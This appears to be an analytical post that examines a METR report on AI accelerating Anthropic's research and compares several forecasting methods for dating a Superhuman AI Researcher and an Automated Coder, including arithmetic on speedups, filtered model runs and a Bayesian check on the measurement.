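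METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of METR's report, gives part of the reasoning. Research has diminishing returns and depends on compute, so a clear acceleration probably requires some other input to have grown remarkably. AI labour is the obvious candidate, but this argument doesn't establish the 80% figure.

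Outsiders can't check the 80% either. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's roughly 100-page report, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

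### From a doubling to 1.7

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. The index rose 90% faster than before, and 80% of that increase is 72%, for a pace of 1.72 times the earlier one. Using METR's rounded figure of a doubling gives 1.8.

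The uncertainty is wide. If the true acceleration is 1.3x, the speedup from AI is only 1.24x, and if it is 3x, the speedup from AI is 2.6x. If the pace has doubled but AI caused only half of the increase, the speedup from AI is 1.5x.

Speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold requires staff to become much more than 1.7 times as productive, because researchers also need compute for experiments and part of AI progress comes from bigger training runs. Under the conversion Greenblatt used for Anthropic's staff survey, staff working 1.7 times as fast would make software research 1.34 times as fast and overall progress only 1.23 times as fast. To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, they would have to work 3.7 times as fast, or 4.9 times if software accounts for half of progress instead of two thirds.

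The AI Futures Model requires even more. By a rough calculation from its published median values, coding would have to be 9 to 15 times as fast as without AI if AI helped with nothing else. Kokotajlo's August inputs imply a coding speedup of about 2.5 by November, so it is unsurprising that his version of the model, the most aggressive of the authors' versions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November 2026.

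Other forecasters were surprised too. According to Zvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

### Dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher

The November update mainly forecasts the *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. SAR comes later than the Automated Coder (AC) because it also requires the judgement to choose and interpret experiments. Lifland and colleagues estimated its date in several ways.

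| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels, extended | late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point, extended | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7 | February 2027 |

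The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It assumes that AIs' research taste keeps improving at the recent pace, with no further acceleration from automation. It gives a date of July or September, depending on whether the calculation accounts for uncertainty in the parameters.

If the recent pace is twice the historical one, the ten months from the update to September 2027 contain 20 months of progress at the historical pace. The same progress would take until about the end of February 2028 at 1.3 times the historical pace, and until about June 2027 at three times. METR's range alone moves the date by about nine months.

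The faster pace can't explain Lifland's whole revision. Even at the old pace, the same 20 months of progress would end in July 2028, a year and a half before his August median of January 2030 for the easier AC milestone. Doubling the speed of all progress from November 2026 would only bring that AC date forward to about June 2028. To expect an SAR in 2027, he must also have decided that AIs need less progress to get there.

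Lifland and colleagues present the constant pace as a cautious assumption because it leaves out further automation. But ideas get harder to find, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold the pace steady. METR has found no strong diminishing returns so far, which makes this less worrying, though it isn't confident that it has identified all the bottlenecks.

The second method extrapolates from what staff report about their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and individual gains don't translate directly into a faster company.

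The other figures suggest that 12 is too high. By Greenblatt's conversion, a real twelvefold speedup would make overall progress nearly three times as fast, well above METR's central estimate. If the true speedup is 3.7, which corresponds to overall progress 1.7 times as fast, employees are reporting about four times their actual gain. If that exaggeration has grown since April, the trend is too steep and the extrapolated date is too early.

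Growth in uplift looks slower outside Anthropic. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. Those estimates imply that the gain doubled about every seven months. Anthropic's surveys and polls, which aren't strictly comparable with one another, imply that it doubled about every three months between April and October 2026. METR's respondents were describing the value of their work, which can rise by less than their speed, but they also expected growth to slow, forecasting a multiplier of only 2.5 for March 2027.

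Mid-2028 is still the latest date in the table. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential may be too conservative and the self-reports too optimistic, in which case the two errors would partly cancel.

The third method uses Anthropic's published ratings of how much of its AI research Claude does. In a September post, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from under 1% in February. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in about February 2028. An S-shaped curve that starts at 1% reaches 99% in about June 2027. The late-2027 date lies between them. With half a year of growth to fit, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

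Another problem with the ratings is that Anthropic used its own models to produce them. Work that Claude leads also still has human supervision. An AI could lead nearly all of a company's research tasks and still fall short of an SAR if the research needed that supervision to stay on course.

The fourth method compares uplift with the ECI. If each additional point on the index multiplied uplift by the same factor, the present speedup would be hard to explain, so Lifland and colleagues infer that the factor has been growing. They extend that growth in a straight line. Using the staff's self-reported uplift, they get an SAR date of December 2027. Assuming there was no meaningful automation a year ago, they get an earlier date, July 2027, because the whole speedup, if it is real, must then have appeared within twelve months.

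Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year if there is a *software-only singularity*, in which AIs improve their own software so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. This assumes that AI's contribution to research grows faster than research gets harder, and whether it does is the main question.

The first four methods are not independent because they all rely on measurements, ratings or surveys from Anthropic over roughly the same year. If Anthropic had an unusually good year for some other reason, all four would give dates that are too early.

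### Keeping only the runs that match

The earliest date comes from the December 2025 model with its parameter distributions unchanged. Lifland and colleagues simulated many possible futures, kept the runs that matched an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026, and looked at when those runs reached an SAR. The median was February 2027, three months after the update.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4 in 100 runs have an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Reaching that level so early takes an unusual combination of parameters, which usually makes later progress fast too. In the median run that meets this threshold, AIs already have the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026 and reach the SAR five months later.

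The available evidence doesn't fit that feature of the runs well. People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting staff, with only some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The AIs could still have the taste of a median researcher, since assistants can have good judgement and designing evaluations is only one kind of research, but AIs with that much taste would probably do better.

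Lifland and colleagues also tried a second filter, which required the runs to show an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 as well, and this made the dates later. Runs that pass only the November filter tend to have risen from a lower level in May, so they are growing faster when they reach 1.7. Adding one data point removed many of the most explosive runs, which suggests that the February date depends a lot on how steeply the runs that passed the November filter were rising.

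Filtering accounts for AI's growing contribution to its own improvement, which the simple extrapolations mostly leave out. Unlike them, it can also forecast what happens after the SAR. It is the correct calculation for someone who is sure of both the model and the measurement.

### What the update implies for the Automated Coder

An AI workforce that can replace all of a company's researchers has to write the code for their experiments, so the AC should arrive no later than the SAR. All the authors now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially, so their medians for the AC must be no later than the end of 2027. That is at least two years earlier than Lifland's median in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* and at least one year earlier than Halstead's.

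Kokotajlo's November 2027 median for the AC doesn't have to move much to satisfy this condition, but the rest of his August forecast does. He had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029, about a year after his AC median. If the gap is still a year, an SAR in September 2027 would mean that the AC arrived around September 2026. The update implies either that the AC already exists or that the gap is much shorter than he thought.

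A second way to date the AC is to put the new speedup into August's simple uplift formula. The table assumes an uplift of 20 at the AC and counts from 10 November 2026. The first row carries Kokotajlo's August value forward. The next two use the staff speedups needed for a 1.7-fold pace under Greenblatt's conversion, and the last two use the coding speedups needed under the AI Futures Model.

| Coding uplift in November 2026 | Gain doubles in 3.5 months | Gain doubles in 5 months |
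|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | December 2027 | May 2028 |
| 3.7 | September 2027 | January 2028 |
| 4.9 | July 2027 | October 2027 |
| 9 | March 2027 | May 2027 |
| 15 | December 2026 | January 2027 |

In the two middle rows, the AC arrives between July 2027 and January 2028. The update's simple methods give roughly the same dates for the SAR, which would leave almost no gap between the milestones. An SAR in mid-2027 fits better with the last two rows, in which AI already makes coding about ten times as fast, but only the self-reports suggest a speedup near that size.

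METR's report most directly implies an AC date in the second half of 2027, give or take about half a year. That is close to Kokotajlo's August forecast and well before Lifland's. The staff speedups are averages over all research work, though, and AI probably speeds up coding by more than the average, which would favour the earlier end of that range.

### The model, the measurement and the unlikely runs

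The filter accounts only for the possibility that the world is one of the forecast's unlikely cases. An observation that the forecast gave less than a 4% chance could also mean that the model is wrong or that the observation is mistaken.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose someone trusts the AI Futures Model completely, and so gives a 4% chance that the true speedup is 1.7 or more. Suppose also that an investigation like METR's would report a speedup that large half the time when it is real, and 10% of the time when the true speedup is smaller. Out of 1,000 cases, 40 have a large speedup, and 20 of those produce the report. Of the other 960, 96 produce it by mistake. Only 20 of the 116 reports are correct, so after reading one, this person should give a 17% chance that the speedup is 1.7 or more. If the false-report rate were 1% instead of 10%, the chance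 would be 68%, still below the 100% implied by the filter.

By the same kind of calculation, a speedup of this size is evidence against the model. Someone who was 70% confident in the model beforehand, and thought such a speedup had a 25% chance if the model was wrong, should be only about 27% confident in the model once convinced that the speedup is real. The February date is relevant only if both the measurement and the model are right.

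Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model and considered changing its parameters and structure. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates for an error concerns coding when AIs are close to the AC.

Based on the model's equations, the error could be in three places, and each would affect the dates differently. AI may speed up coding far more than the August inputs allowed, in which case the AC is very close. A shortage of compute for experiments may hold research back less than it does in the model. Moderate coding help would then be enough to explain METR's estimate, and the AC could be further off, but each gain would lead to faster progress. Or AI may already be contributing good ideas about what to try, which would bring the SAR closer but would be little evidence about the AC. METR saw no evidence that experiment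 compute will be a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, which slightly favours the second explanation, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

Zvi thinks the people who were surprised had made a mistake earlier, because the companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. He changed his own views only slightly. His argument supports rejecting the August model, but the companies have an interest in seeming to be ahead, so their claims are a poor basis for choosing its replacement.

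### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

METR lists several ways it could have overestimated the acceleration. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, the AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and factors other than AI may have contributed more than METR thought. If Anthropic's normal growth rate were a quarter higher than the one METR used, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.5, and AI's 80% share of it would make progress only 1.4 times as fast.

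METR also lists reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further recently, and AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

The acceleration could also have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Companies began releasing such models in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone doesn't explain a change that began in October 2025. Continued improvements to their training might explain some of the change.

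Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. He suspected that Mythos's jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's finding on compute directly addresses that suspicion. By November, according to Zvi, Todd was extrapolating Anthropic's automation ratings to nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

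Anthropic's statements were more cautious than METR's. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in its August risk report, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI, though by Zvi's account it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5.

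These statements conflict with METR's estimate less than they seem to. METR says that the pace has doubled in total and that AI caused most of the increase, which puts AI's own contribution at a factor of about 1.7, less than a doubling. The main disagreement is about how much Anthropic had told the public. METR also saw the private version of the August report and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

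METR had found a similar fault in Anthropic's previous risk report. In its review of that report, from February, METR (2026) said that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and wording. It also warned that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. That warning now looks well founded, because by METR's account most of the speedup came from AI assisting people.

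A real acceleration in AI research may not sustain itself. In a September paper, Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, and his coauthors judged that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. If AI's help stopped growing, diminishing returns would gradually bring the pace back down. The dates from the filtered model and from Davidson's toy model depend on the loop becoming self-sustaining, and a single measurement of the current pace can't show that it has. A series of measurements could show this if the speedup kept growing while compute and staff grew no faster than before.

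Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They gave a 35–65% chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, and called for a pause or substantial slowdown in frontier AI development.

Based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace and where it stands against that policy in the following weeks.
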